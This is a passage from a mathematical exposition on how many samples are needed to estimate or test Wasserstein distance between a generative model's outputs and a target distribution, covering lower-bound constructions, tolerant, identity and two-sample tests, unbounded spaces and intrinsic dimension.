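The two new bounds differ greatly in the sample sizes they allow, though they look nearly the same and Niles-Weed and Rigollet call theirs slightly stronger. In ten dimensions with 1.5 billion samples, log log n/log n is about 0.14, and its tenth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leaving aside the unspecified constants, Liang's bound alone would allow an estimator that uses 250 million times fewer samples than learning does. In Niles-Weed and Rigollet's bound, the logarithm multiplies n itself, so the possible reduction is only a factor of log n, about 21 here.

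Niles-Weed and Rigollet's paper leaves open whether any estimator achieves even that logarithmic saving. For total variation on a finite set, the corresponding saving is achievable. Neither paper gives numerical constants, so these theorems show how the required n grows as ε shrinks, but not the minimum n for a particular ε.

### Why the samples don't reveal the distance

Both proofs construct two families of distributions at different distances from P and show that their samples look the same.

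Let P put equal mass on 2k points of a regular grid with spacing s, and group the points into k pairs of neighbours. Each Q in the example gives every pair the correct mass, 1/k, but splits it unevenly, with a fraction (1+θ)/2 on one point and (1−θ)/2 on the other, where θ can differ from pair to pair. We can turn Q into P by moving mass |θ|/(2k) between the two points of each pair. This plan is optimal because misplaced mass has to travel at least s to reach another grid point. W1(Q,P) is therefore s/2 times the average of |θ|.

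Now choose θ at random for each pair, in one of two ways:

- **Family A:** θ is 1/2 or −1/2, with equal probability.
- **Family B:** θ is 0 with probability 3/4, and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability.

The average of |θ| is 1/2 in family A and 1/4 in family B, so a distribution from family A is about twice as far from P.

Suppose that three samples land in the same pair. The probability of each outcome, such as two on the left point and one on the right, is a polynomial in θ of degree 3. We don't know θ, so we average this polynomial over the family. The odd powers of θ average to zero in both families, and θ² averages to 1/4 in both, so every outcome has the same probability under A and B. The same is true for pairs with one or two samples. Only a pair with at least four samples can help to tell the families apart, because θ⁴ averages to 1/16 in A and 1/4 in B.

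With a million pairs and 50,000 samples, there is a 78 percent chance that no pair receives four samples. In that case, the data give no information about which family Q came from, so any estimate of W1 must be badly wrong for at least one family.

With more samples, some pairs will receive four or more, so the families must match in more moments (averages of powers of θ). Two symmetric distributions on the interval from −1 to 1 can have the same first 2K moments and still differ in the average of |θ| by an amount of order 1/K, because |θ| has a corner at zero that a polynomial of degree 2K can't approximate closely. The number of moments needed grows very slowly with n. If a billion samples fall on a billion pairs, there is a 6 percent chance that any pair receives more than twelve, so twelve matching moments are enough. The averages of |θ| can still differ by about 0.05.

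Liang carries out this argument on the cube with P uniform. For β = 0, the construction divides the cube into about n cells of width n^(−1/d) and adds to the uniform density in each cell a small wave with total mass zero and height proportional to θ. The W1 distance to P is then proportional to the cell width times the average of |θ|. Liang matches about log n/log log n moments, so no test based on n samples can distinguish the two families as n grows. Their distances to P still differ by about n^(−1/d) divided by the number of matched moments, which gives the factor log log n/log n in the theorem.

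Niles-Weed and Rigollet lose less because they use two families that differ much more, letting the mass of each point vary freely around its correct value. In the family far from P, a large share of the points have no mass. In the family near P, almost every point has close to the correct mass, but a few have far too much. These heavy points produce as many coincidences as the missing points do in the other family, and the numbers of triples, quadruples and so on also match. Counting coincidences therefore fails as described earlier, and so do more elaborate counts. With n samples and a large enough multiple of n log n points, the two error probabilities of any test between the families add up to at least 0.9, compared with 1 for guessing without looking at the data.

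### What a tolerant test costs

A tolerant test doesn't have to report the distance, so one might hope that it would be cheaper than an estimate. Niles-Weed and Rigollet's argument rules this out too, because the core of it is a testing problem:

1. Take k outcomes and ask whether a distribution on them has at most a small fraction η of its mass misplaced relative to the uniform distribution, or at least a quarter.
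2. Assign the outcomes to the points of a grid in the cube with spacing k^(−1/d). Every sample of an outcome becomes a sample of a point in the cube.
3. If at least a quarter of the mass is misplaced, W1 is at least k^(−1/d)/4, since misplaced mass has to travel at least one grid spacing. Call this value ε.
4. If at most η is misplaced, W1 should be at most ε/2. This could fail if all the surplus were on one side of the cube and all the deficit on the other. Assigning the outcomes to grid points at random mixes surplus and deficit, so most of the misplaced mass finds a place nearby. For a small enough constant η, W1 is then below ε/2 with probability at least 0.9.

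A tolerant test for W1 on the cube would therefore solve the problem on k outcomes, which takes about k/log k samples. Since k = (1/(4ε))^d, the number of samples needed grows exponentially in d, as (1/(4ε))^d up to a logarithmic factor. Do Ba and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of embedding for tests without tolerance, where the exponent is smaller. Chewi and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, a test that uses n samples and must accept when the distance is below ε and reject when it is above 2ε works only if ε is at least of order n^(−1/d).

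Much of this cost comes from the demand that the test pass every model within ε/2. Canonne and colleagues worked out how the cost on k outcomes depends on the tolerance. Let the test accept when the L1 distance (twice the misplaced mass) is at most ε₁ and reject when it is at least ε₂. Up to constants and one factor of log k, the number of samples needed is

$$\frac{\sqrt k}{\varepsilon_2^2}\;+\;\frac{k}{\log k}\,\max\left\{\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2},\Big(\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2}\Big)^2\right\}$$

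The formula is the lower bound, and the number of samples their algorithm needs is given by the same formula without the division by log k. The table evaluates both for a million outcomes and a test that must reject when a quarter of the mass is misplaced (ε₂ = 0.5). It sets all constants to 1, so only the growth down each column is meaningful.

| Misplaced mass that the test must accept | Lower bound | Upper bound |
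|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.05% | 4,300 | 8,000 |
| 0.5% | 6,900 | 44,000 |
| 5% | 33,000 | 400,000 |
| 12.5% | 76,000 | 1,000,000 |

Gregory and Paul Valiant had already shown that the required number of samples is of order k/log k at the bottom of the table, where the two thresholds differ by a factor of two.

A small tolerance keeps the number of samples needed at the same order, because the second term is no larger than the first as long as ε₁ is at most about 1/√k and also at most ε₂/k^(1/4). In the example, this limit is 0.05 percent of the mass. Above the limit, the number of samples rises in proportion to the tolerance. If the same trade-off carries over to W1 through the grid, the limit is tiny in high dimensions. For ε = 0.05 in ten dimensions, the grid has 5¹⁰ points, or about 10 million. A test that uses about as many samples as one without tolerance would then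 be sure to pass only models within about ε/1,500 of the target.

For each outcome, Canonne and colleagues' algorithm counts the model samples (X) and target samples (Y) that show it, then computes (X−Y)² − X − Y. Subtracting X and Y removes the contribution of sampling noise to the squared difference, so on average only the true difference remains. The algorithm then divides each term by a scale factor, estimated from separate samples, and adds up the results. The scale factor stops a single outcome with far too much mass from dominating the sum, which was the weakness of simply counting coincidences. The algorithm doesn't need ε₁ as an input, and it becomes more tolerant as the number of samples grows.

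When P is known only through samples, the formula gains a term of order k^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3), but the part that depends on ε₁ stays the same. Canonne and colleagues also extend the result to non-uniform targets, for which the number of extra samples that tolerance requires depends on how hard the target is to learn and on how many outcomes carry most of its mass. A tolerant test therefore needs the extra samples that learning requires and a plain identity test does not.

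### Faster rates for distributions that are far apart

Some published rates seem to contradict this. Chizat and colleagues prove that in more than four dimensions, the plug-in estimate of the squared distance W2² has an average error of order n^(−2/d) for any two distributions on a set of diameter 1. Because W1 is never larger than W2, a good estimate of W2 could also certify closeness in W1. At this rate, halving the error in ten dimensions would take 32 times as many samples instead of 1,024 times as many.

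The gain is easiest to see when Q is a shifted copy of P, an example that Manole and Niles-Weed (2021), in *Sharp Convergence Rates for Empirical Optimal Transport with Smooth Costs*, work through. Let z be the shift, and let e be the extra displacement of a parcel of mass caused by sampling error. The squared travel is

$$\|z+e\|^2=\|z\|^2+2\,z\cdot e+\|e\|^2$$

The first term is the true squared distance. The average of the middle term depends only on the error in the sample mean, which is of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension. The last term is the average of ‖e‖², which is of order n^(−2/d) because e is of order n^(−1/d). Manole and Niles-Weed show that the faster rate holds for general pairs of distributions and for other smooth transport costs. They also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

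But a certificate concerns W2, not its square. The difference between two squares is the difference between the numbers times their sum, so an error in W2² becomes an error in W2 after division by roughly W2 itself. Chizat and colleagues' bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|W_2(Q_n,P_n)-W_2(Q,P)\big|\;\le\;\frac{C_d\,n^{-2/d}}{W_2(Q,P)}$$

where Pₙ is the empirical distribution of n samples from P. When Q and P are far apart, the denominator is harmless and the faster rate survives. In a five-dimensional experiment, Chizat and colleagues found that the error in W2 fell like n^(−2/5) when the two distributions had different means, but only like n^(−1/5) when the distributions were equal.

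Certification concerns small distances. To tell whether W2 is below ε/2 or above ε, we need an error of about ε/4 when W2 is about ε. The bound then requires n^(−2/d) to be at most a constant times ε², so n must be at least a constant times (1/ε)^d, the same exponent as for learning. The faster rate helps to measure the distance when a model is clearly far from its target, but near the threshold the division by W2 cancels the gain.

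For W1, the estimation rate does not improve even when the two distributions are far apart. Manole and Niles-Weed's general bound for W_p, with p between 1 and 2, is of order n^(−p/d) when the distributions are at least a fixed distance apart, and at p = 1 this is the ordinary n^(−1/d). This happens because two distributions can be far apart in W1 while half of their mass coincides. For that half, z is zero, so sampling error adds ‖e‖ to the cost rather than ‖e‖².

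## Testing whether the model equals the target exactly

An identity test only has to distinguish Q = P from W1(Q,P) ≥ ε. On the unit cube in d > 4 dimensions, this takes about (1/ε)^(d/2) samples, the square root of the roughly (1/ε)^d needed to learn the distribution. If we know P only through data, the corresponding two-sample test takes about (1/ε)^(2d/3).

### Counting repeats

The saving comes from counting coincidences, as in the earlier example with a million cells. Suppose that P spreads its mass evenly over k cells, and let qᵢ be the mass that Q puts in cell i. Let τ be the L1 distance between the two, Σ|qᵢ − 1/k|, so the misplaced mass is τ/2. Two independent samples from Q land in the same cell with probability Σqᵢ², and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

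$$\sum_i q_i^2=\frac1k+\sum_i\Big(q_i-\frac1k\Big)^2\;\ge\;\frac{1+\tau^2}{k}$$

Repeats are therefore rarest when Q = P. *Distribution Testing with a Confused Collector* (Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2023) describes the standard test, which counts the pairs of samples that share a cell and rejects the model if there are too many.

With n samples, we expect about n²/(2k) matching pairs if Q = P, and at least (1 + τ²) times as many if the distance is τ. The count varies between runs by about the square root of its mean, or n/√(2k). The excess of τ²n²/(2k) pairs is larger than this variation once n is above √(2k)/τ², so the test needs on the order of √k/τ² samples.

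For example, with a million cells and 5 percent of the mass misplaced, τ = 0.1. With 500,000 samples, a perfect model produces about 125,000 matching pairs, with a standard deviation of 354. A model that misplaces 5 percent of the mass produces at least 1,250 more. Learning the cell masses to the same accuracy would take on the order of k/τ², or 100 million, samples.

No other test can do much better. *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a Q in which half of the cells have mass (1+τ)/k and the other half have (1−τ)/k. If we don't know which cells are heavier, a cell with a single sample provides no evidence, so we need some cells to be sampled more than once. According to the paper, Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron introduced this testing problem in 2000 while studying graphs, in 2008 Liam Paninski determined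 how many samples are needed for uniform targets, and in 2013 Gregory and Paul Valiant did so for all specified targets.

Testing against a specified non-uniform target takes at most a constant factor more samples than testing against a uniform one. Goldreich's reduction cuts each cell into pieces of equal mass under P and moves each sample to a random piece of its cell. Apart from some rounding, this makes the target uniform over about k pieces and leaves the L1 distance unchanged.

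### When the target is known only through data

Without a formula for P, we can't cut its cells into equal pieces, and many repeats may only mean that P has some heavy cells, which can hide a difference between Q and P.

Suppose that P and Q each put half their mass on the same n heavy cells and spread the other half over about k light cells, which are either the same for both or completely separate. We draw n samples from each distribution. If the light cells are the same, about n²/k of them appear in both samples. On the order of n heavy cells also appear in both, and this number varies by about √n. We can't identify the heavy cells and exclude them, because each gets only about one sample. We can therefore detect the shared light cells only when n²/k is larger than √n, which means that n must be larger than k^(2/3).

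A test that achieves this cost splits each sample into two batches of size n. For each cell, let X and X′ be the counts in the two model batches, and Y and Y′ the counts in the two target batches. The test statistic is

$$Z=\frac1n\sum_{\text{cells}}\big(|X-Y|+|X'-Y'|-|X-X'|-|Y-Y'|\big)$$

If Q = P, all four differences have the same average, so Z averages zero whatever P is. Canonne and Sun (2022) give a short proof that otherwise, for n up to k, Z averages at least a constant times τ²n/k. Replacing one sample changes Z by at most 4/n, so Z varies by about 1/√n. Setting τ²n/k equal to 1/√n gives n = k^(2/3)/τ^(4/3). For n above k, the average is at least of order τ²√(n/k), up to a cap of order τ, and the same calculation gives n = √k/τ². The number of samples the two-sample test needs is the larger of these two values of n.

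Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, who introduced this statistic in 2021, also determined how the number of samples needed depends on the error probability δ. The term with k^(2/3) grows as the cube root of log(1/δ), so lowering δ from 5 percent to one in a million raises that term by only two thirds.

### From cells to Wasserstein distance

Do Ba and colleagues turn these discrete tests into a test for W1 by running one on each of a series of nested grids. By the multiscale inequality from the section on convergence, W1(Q,P) is at most √d·2^(−J) plus √d times the sum of 2^(−j)Δⱼ over grids 1 to J, where Δⱼ is now the L1 distance between the cell masses of Q and P on grid j. In that notation, the algorithm is:

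1. Choose J so that the cells of the finest grid have diameter at most ε/2.
2. On each grid j, replace every sample by the cell that contains it, and test whether Q and P have the same cell masses. The test must detect an L1 distance of τⱼ = 2^j·ε/(2√d·J) and may err with probability at most 1/(3J).
3. Pass the model only if it passes on every grid.

If Q = P, the cell masses agree on every grid, and the probability that any of the J tests rejects the model is at most 1/3. If W1(Q,P) ≥ ε, the finest cells account for at most ε/2 of the distance, so the sum over grids accounts for the rest. Therefore Δⱼ ≥ τⱼ on at least one of the J grids, and the test on that grid rejects the model with probability at least 2/3. All J tests can use the same samples. Repeating the whole procedure 25 times on fresh samples and taking a majority vote reduces the error probability from 1/3 to below 5 percent.

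When P is specified, grid j has 2^(dj) cells and its test costs about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2^{dj}}}{\tau_j^2}\;=\;\frac{4dJ^2}{\varepsilon^2}\;2^{\,j(d/2-2)}$$

In fewer than four dimensions, the exponent is negative, so the coarsest grid requires the most samples, about 1/ε². In more than four dimensions, the finest grid requires the most. There 2^J is about 2√d/ε, so for fixed d the number of samples is about (1/ε)^(d/2). In four dimensions, all the grids require the same number. The test therefore requires about (1/ε)^max(2, d/2) samples in any fixed dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

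For a target known through data, the two-sample test needs k^(2/3)/τ^(4/3) samples, and the same calculation gives (1/ε)^(2d/3) on the finest grid. Do Ba and colleagues obtained this rate only for d ≥ 6, and 1/ε² for d ≤ 2, because the discrete test they had in 2009 needed k^(2/3)/τ⁴ samples. That is too many on coarse grids, where τⱼ is small. Ferreira Pinto and Harms used the better discrete test and obtained (1/ε)^max(2, 2d/3) in every dimension, which closed the gap for d = 3, 4 and 5. Their bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with d.

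The algorithm uses only the cell of each sample, so it can work with coarse labels. Ferreira Pinto and Harms study samples labelled by a "confused collector", such as an image classifier that can't distinguish red squirrels from grey ones. Merging outputs can hide any difference in total variation, but it can't hide a large W1 if the merged outputs are close together. The tester can check the labels by querying the classifier at chosen points, and return no verdict if the groups of outputs that share a label are too wide. If the groups are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, as in a decision tree, this check takes few queries and the number of samples needed stays of the same order.

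### Why fewer samples are not enough

The lower bounds use the embedding described for tolerant tests, but start from a discrete problem that requires no tolerance. On a grid of k points with spacing k^(−1/d), two distributions at L1 distance 1 are at least k^(−1/d)/2 apart in W1, so a W1 test for ε = k^(−1/d)/2 would also solve the discrete problem. The test therefore needs about √k samples for a specified target, or k^(2/3) for a target known only through samples. Since k = (1/(2ε))^d, these bounds are (1/ε)^(d/2) and (1/ε)^(2d/3), up to factors that depend on d.

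In low dimensions, a two-point example gives the lower bound. Let P put mass 1/2 on each of two points a distance 1 apart, and let Q put mass 1/2 + ε on one and 1/2 − ε on the other. Then W1(P, Q) = ε, and distinguishing P from Q takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

For one target, we can calculate a lower bound on the number of samples n. Let the target P be uniform on the k = 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) points of the grid with spacing 0.2 in the ten-dimensional unit cube. Let the model Q be uniform on a randomly chosen half of them. Half of the mass is misplaced and must travel at least 0.2, so W1 is at least 0.1. Until a point repeats, samples from either distribution are a random list of distinct grid points, so a test can't distinguish P from Q. The probability of any repeat among n samples from Q is at most n²/k. A test with both error probabilities at 5 percent needs this probability to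 be at least 0.9, so n must be at least about 7,400.

The table compares the number of samples needed at ε = 0.1 to learn Q, run a two-sample test and run an identity test. It uses (1/ε)^max(2, d) for learning, (1/ε)^max(2, 2d/3) for the two-sample test and (1/ε)^max(2, d/2) for the identity test, ignoring constants and logarithms, including factors that depend on the dimension.

| d | Learning | Two-sample test | Identity test |
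|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁶ | 10⁵ |
| 30 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁵ |

The constants are so large that the table's entries indicate only how the required number of samples grows. In ten dimensions, the table lists 10⁵ samples for the identity test. Some targets need at least 7,400, but the algorithm's guarantee requires tens of billions, because the formula for the finest grid gives about 4 × 10¹⁰ before including the discrete test's unspecified constant. In thirty dimensions, the half-empty grid argument implies that any algorithm needs at least 4 × 10¹¹ samples, which makes the test impractical.

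The number of samples still grows exponentially with d when ε is proportional to the diameter of the cube. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound from coding theory guarantees a set of at least 2^(d/2) corners, any two of which differ in at least 11 percent of their coordinates and so are at least 0.33√d apart. If P is uniform on this set and Q is uniform on half of it, W1 is at least 0.16√d, or 16 percent of the diameter, but a test needs about 2^(d/4) samples. For a small colour image with 3,072 dimensions, that is about 10²³¹ samples.

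Testing with ordinary samples takes many of them because they rarely land in the same cell. Falahatgar and colleagues study a tester that can choose any set of cells and request samples from Q restricted to that set. If it restricts Q to two cells with masses (1+τ)/k and (1−τ)/k, the samples behave like flips of a coin with bias τ/2, and about 1/τ² of them are enough to detect the difference. They show that testing identity this way takes about 1/τ² samples, up to logarithmic factors, for any specified target and any number of cells. On the nested grids, the test would need roughly dJ²/ε² samples, with no exponential growth in d. But ordinary generative models don't offer restricted samples. Imitating them by discarding every output outside two chosen cells takes about k/2 attempts per sample, which is worse than testing with ordinary samples.

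### Other spaces and easier targets

Deng and colleagues extend the identity test to any bounded metric space. For a distance r, let N(r) be the size of a net, which is a set of points more than r apart that comes within r of every point in the space. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for the worst target is the largest value of

$$\Big(\frac r\varepsilon\Big)^2\sqrt{N(r)}$$

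over all r from ε/8 up to the diameter of the space. On the cube, N(r) grows like r^(−d), and the formula gives the rates above.

Their algorithm links every point to the nearest point of a fine net, links each of those to the nearest point of a coarser net, and so on until all the points are joined in a tree. Distances along the tree are never shorter than direct distances, so if W1 is at least ε in the original space, it is also at least ε on the tree. W1 is easy to compute on a tree because the mass that must cross each link is the difference between the masses that Q and P put beyond it. The problem again reduces to comparing cell masses at each level.

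Those are worst-case costs, and some targets are much cheaper. For k cells with masses pᵢ under P, Gregory and Paul Valiant showed that the √k in the cost can be replaced by

$$\Big(\sum_i p_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

with small corrections. This equals √k when P is uniform, and 1 when P has all its mass in one cell. Suppose that P spreads 99 percent of its mass evenly over 100 cells and the remaining 1 percent over a million others. The formula then gives 28, compared with 1,000 for a uniform target on a million cells.

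Deng and colleagues extend this to W1 for targets that satisfy a doubling condition, which means that doubling the radius of any ball multiplies its mass under P by at most a constant. Their upper and lower bounds depend on the particular P and nearly match. The uniform distribution on the cube satisfies the condition, and testing against it takes (1/ε)^max(2, d/2) samples, up to logarithmic factors. A target with a very simple formula can therefore require as many samples as the worst case. Testing takes fewer samples when P concentrates its mass in few cells.

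### The remaining logarithms

The algorithm of Do Ba and colleagues gives every grid the same share of the distance and of the permitted error. This wastes samples, because one end of the series is usually much harder to test than the other. *Minimax Wasserstein Testing under Differential Privacy* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) gives larger shares to the harder grids, which removes most of the logarithmic factors. In more than four dimensions, for example, the coarse grids need so few samples that small shares are enough, and the finest grids no longer lose a factor of J.

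Their results describe the smallest W1 that a test with n samples can detect. For a specified target on the cube, when both distributions have bounded densities, it is of order

$$\begin{cases} n^{-1/2} & (d<4)\\ n^{-1/2}(\log n)^{1/4} & (d=4)\\ n^{-2/d} & (d>4)\end{cases}$$

The rates for d ≠ 4 also hold without bounded densities. For two-sample tests, the smallest detectable distance is of order n^(−1/2) for d ≤ 3 and n^(−3/(2d)) for d ≥ 4, with no logarithmic factors in any dimension. The constants depend on d, and Lee and colleagues don't give values for them.

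The logarithm at d = 4 comes from models that have errors on all the grids at once. A rough calculation explains the power of 1/4. Suppose errors with random signs contribute a distance w on each of J grids. Their squares add up, so W1 is about w√J. In four dimensions, the excess of repeats on each grid is about nw² times its random variation, and combining J grids raises this ratio to nw²√J. The errors are undetectable while the ratio is below about 1, so w² can be as large as 1/(n√J), and W1 can reach J^(1/4)/√n. Since J is proportional to log n, this gives the rate in the theorem. With a million samples, (log n)^(1/4) is only about 1.9.

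Earlier lower bounds lacked this factor because their proofs put all the errors on a single grid. In four dimensions, the upper and lower bounds still don't match for distributions without bounded densities. The best upper bound Lee and colleagues prove there is n^(−1/2)·log n·log log n.

The tests in their paper also satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much any one observation can affect the chance of a pass. This matters when the target sample consists of medical records, for instance. At a fixed level of privacy, the rates on the cube match those without privacy up to a constant factor, apart from the unsettled logarithm at d = 4. Stronger privacy makes that factor larger.

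### What a pass certifies

As we saw in the first section, an identity test rarely passes a bad model, but it may pass or fail a good model that isn't perfect. If P is uniform on the ten-dimensional grid with 60 million points and we draw 50,000 samples, we expect 21 matching pairs from a perfect model and 41 from a model that has lost half of the points. If we fail any model with more than 30 pairs, the probability of failing the perfect model and the probability of passing the other are each below 5 percent.

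A model might follow P exactly, except that it returns the same memorised output 0.03 percent of the time. Its W1 distance from P is below 0.001, less than a hundredth of the threshold of 0.1. But the memorised output appears about 15 times among the 50,000 samples and adds roughly 110 matching pairs, so the model fails the test more than 99 percent of the time.

Drawing more samples makes a good model more likely to fail, because the expected number of pairs from the memorised output grows like n², while the random variation in the count grows only like n. A fail shows that Q differs from P, which we could have assumed before drawing any samples. To avoid failing good models, we need a tolerant test, which requires the much larger number of samples worked out in the last section.

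Identity tests are more useful when exact equality is a realistic possibility, as when checking that a new implementation of a sampler still draws from the same distribution as the old one. In that case, a pass bounds the distance between the two distributions, and a fail is evidence that the new implementation changed the distribution.

### Unbounded outputs

All these results assume a bounded space. We have already seen that samples can miss a tiny mass placed very far away. Lee and colleagues use this to prove that on an unbounded space, without further assumptions, no number of samples is enough even for an identity test:

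1. Let P put all its mass at one point x. Suppose that a test with n samples fails P with probability at most α and passes any Q with W1(Q,P) ≥ ε with probability at most β, where α + β < 1.
2. Let θ = (1 − α − β)/(2n). Because the space is unbounded, it contains a point y at distance at least ε/θ from x.
3. Let Q put mass 1 − θ at x and mass θ at y. The mass at y has to travel to x, so W1(Q,P) is θ times the distance between them, which is at least ε.
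4. All n samples from Q equal x with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nθ. In that case the data are identical to data from P.
5. The probability of a fail can therefore differ between Q and P by at most nθ = (1 − α − β)/2. But the test needs a difference of at least 1 − α − β, which is a contradiction.

With n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and both error probabilities at 5 percent, θ is 0.00045 and y needs to be only 222 units from x. All the samples from Q equal x with probability 0.64, so any test that passes P 95 percent of the time passes this Q at least 60 percent of the time. The result also covers two-sample tests, because anyone who knows P can draw the second sample from it and use a two-sample test as an identity test.

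If the distributions have light tails, the rates for bounded spaces still hold on unbounded ones, up to logarithmic factors. Lee and colleagues assume that both Q and P have mass at most c₁·exp(−c₂r) beyond distance r from the origin. A ball whose radius L is a suitable multiple of log n then contains all the samples with high probability. With c₁ = c₂ = 1 and a million samples, L = 18.4 leaves at most about a 1 percent chance that any sample falls outside. The mass beyond L also contributes very little to W1, so the test for bounded spaces can be run inside the ball. The ball's diameter is of order log n, so the smallest detectable distance grows by a factor of at most order log n.

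In high dimensions this factor could greatly increase the number of samples needed. For an identity test, a factor of log n in the distance becomes a factor of (log n)^(d/2) in the sample size. At a million samples in ten dimensions, that is about 14⁵, or 540,000. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the extra logarithms are necessary.

The tail condition must hold for both the model and the target. Samples from the model can't confirm it, for the same reason that they can't reveal the mass at y, so the model's design must guarantee it. The simplest solution is to clip every output to a fixed range before release, which makes the space bounded. The certificate then applies to the clipped model.

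## When the outputs have simpler structure than their dimension suggests

The sample sizes in the last three sections are large enough for every distribution on the cube, including ones that fill it evenly. Photographs occupy only a small part of the cube, because almost any random choice of 3,072 pixel values looks like noise. If we assume some structure in Q or P, far fewer samples can be enough. But the assumption may fail for a defective model, which is what the certificate is supposed to detect.

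### Low intrinsic dimension

A camera moving around a fixed scene has six degrees of freedom, three for its position and three for its orientation. If the picture changes smoothly as the camera moves, the possible pictures form a set of at most six dimensions, however many pixels they have.

Weed and Bach make this precise with covering numbers. Scale the space to diameter 1, and let N(r) be the smallest number of balls of diameter r that cover a set. The intrinsic dimension s is the limit, as r shrinks, of

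$$\frac{\log N(r)}{\log(1/r)}$$

Covering a smooth s-dimensional surface takes about r^(−s) balls of radius r, so this definition gives it dimension s. Weed and Bach's version also leaves out a share of the mass that shrinks with r, so a few stray outputs don't raise the dimension. They prove that for s > 2 the average of W1(Qₙ,Q) falls essentially as n^(−1/s). For well-behaved sets, such as smooth surfaces and self-similar fractals, no distribution on n points approaches Q at a faster rate.

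The proof is the nested-grid argument with one change. Grid j has 2^(dj) cells, but suppose Q occupies only about 2^(sj) of them. The empty cells contribute no error, so s replaces d in the sum. For the camera, an error of a tenth of the diameter takes on the order of 10⁶ samples instead of 10^3,072, ignoring constants.

### Whose dimension counts

That bound concerns the model distribution Q, which we see only through samples. Q can be high-dimensional even when the target is low-dimensional. For example, if a model of the camera's pictures adds faint noise to every pixel, its outputs have full dimension, and an error bound based on s = 6 is wrong for it.

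Sometimes the model's design settles the question. Suppose that the generator G turns a latent vector z with m coordinates into an output, and that G has Lipschitz constant L, so two outputs are never more than L times as far apart as their latent vectors. Take the best transport plan between n latent draws and the latent distribution, and apply G to both ends of every move. No move becomes more than L times as long, so

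$$W_1(Q_n,Q)\;\le\;L\cdot W_1(\text{latent sample},\ \text{latent distribution})$$

Makridakis (2026) notes in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* that the latent dimension m now determines the rate. If z is uniform on the three-dimensional unit cube and L = 1, 270,000 samples are enough for an average error of 0.1, whatever the number of pixels. With L = 5, the number rises by a factor of 5³, to 34 million.

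Few image generators have such small latent spaces. Block, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances*, note that leading generative adversarial networks, which are trained to fool a second network, often use about 128 latent dimensions. They consider 128 much too large for guarantees of this kind. For a uniform latent vector on the 128-dimensional cube, the volume bound from the section on convergence shows that the latent error stays above a tenth of the cube's diameter until n reaches about 10⁵⁰. Diffusion models, which gradually turn noise into an output, gain nothing because their starting noise has as many coordinates as the output (m = d).

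A small m is not enough by itself either. *Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network with even a single latent coordinate can approximate a distribution on a higher-dimensional surface, by folding a curve until it nearly fills the surface. The network's width in this construction grows super-exponentially as the approximation error shrinks. The folding also makes L large. A curve that passes within 0.01 of every point in the unit square must be at least about 50 units long, so a generator that traces it from the interval between 0 and 1 has an L of at least about 50. In d dimensions the length grows like (1/gap)^(d−1), where gap is the allowed distance from the curve, so the number of samples needed is again exponential in d. L must also be a proven upper bound, since comparing pairs of outputs, however many, gives only a lower bound.

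Fortunately, the certificate doesn't need a bound on the sampling error of Q. A low-dimensional target is enough. To see why, imagine drawing n pairs (x, y) from the cheapest transport plan between Q and P. The x's are ordinary model samples, with empirical distribution Qₙ, and the y's are ordinary target samples, with empirical distribution Pₙ. Moving each x to its partner costs W1(Q,P) on average, and moving Pₙ to P costs W1(Pₙ,P). Together with the fact that the plug-in distance overestimates on average, this gives

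$$W_1(Q,P)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,W_1(Q_n,P)\;\le\;W_1(Q,P)+\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P_n,P)$$

The left-hand inequality is the basis of the one-sided certificate, which adds a margin of order D/√n to the plug-in distance. This inequality holds for every Q on a bounded space, so a wrong assumption about the model's dimension can't cause a defective model to pass. The right-hand inequality determines whether a good model passes, and its last term depends only on the target.

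For example, suppose P varies in ten of the 3,072 coordinates and equals 1/2 in the rest, and Q matches P except for independent noise of up to 0.001 in each of the other coordinates. Q then has full dimension, but the noise moves each output by at most 0.055, so it adds at most that much to the average plug-in distance. The rest of the sampling error falls at the ten-dimensional rate.

Hundrieser, Staudt and Munk (2022), in *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity*, prove a general version of this result for bounded transport costs. The simpler of the two distributions sets the rate, and the other can be arbitrary, even when both are known only through samples. If one of them is supported on finitely many points, the error is of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension. In the dual problem, the best function's values on the simpler distribution's support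 determine its values everywhere else, so the complexity of that support limits how many essentially different functions the proof must consider. The result also explains why the plug-in distance had no bias for the collapsed image model in the section on estimation, since all of that model's outputs were the same. Liang's lower bound is consistent with the result because his target fills the cube.

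The last term can also be measured without knowing the intrinsic dimension. When P is known through data, its counterpart is the average distance between two independent batches of real data, one the size of the model sample and the other the size of the target sample. If this distance plus the margin is well below ε/2, a model within ε/2 of the target will usually pass. If two such batches are more than ε apart, even a perfect model will usually fail.

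### Structure down to the scale of ε

Real data never lie on a perfectly smooth surface, if only because of sensor noise. For a certificate at distance ε, structure much finer than ε doesn't matter. Suppose that N balls of diameter r cover the target's outputs. Match as much mass as possible inside each ball, then move the leftover anywhere in the space. The average leftover is at most ½√(N/n), so

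$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(P_n,P)\;\le\;r+\frac D2\sqrt{\frac Nn}$$

With r = ε/2, it takes N·(D/ε)² samples to bring the average error down to ε, whatever the shape of the distribution inside the balls.

Weed and Bach study distributions that lie in m balls of radius Δ in a space of diameter 1. Their bound for W1 is 12√(m/n), which holds for n up to m/(4Δ²). In the same range, the calculation above gives 1.5√(m/n), which is eight times smaller. With 100 balls of radius 1/30, this smaller bound guarantees an average error of at most 0.1 from 22,500 samples, in any dimension. If the distribution inside each ball has a density, the rate eventually slows to n^(−1/d), but only at errors smaller than we need.

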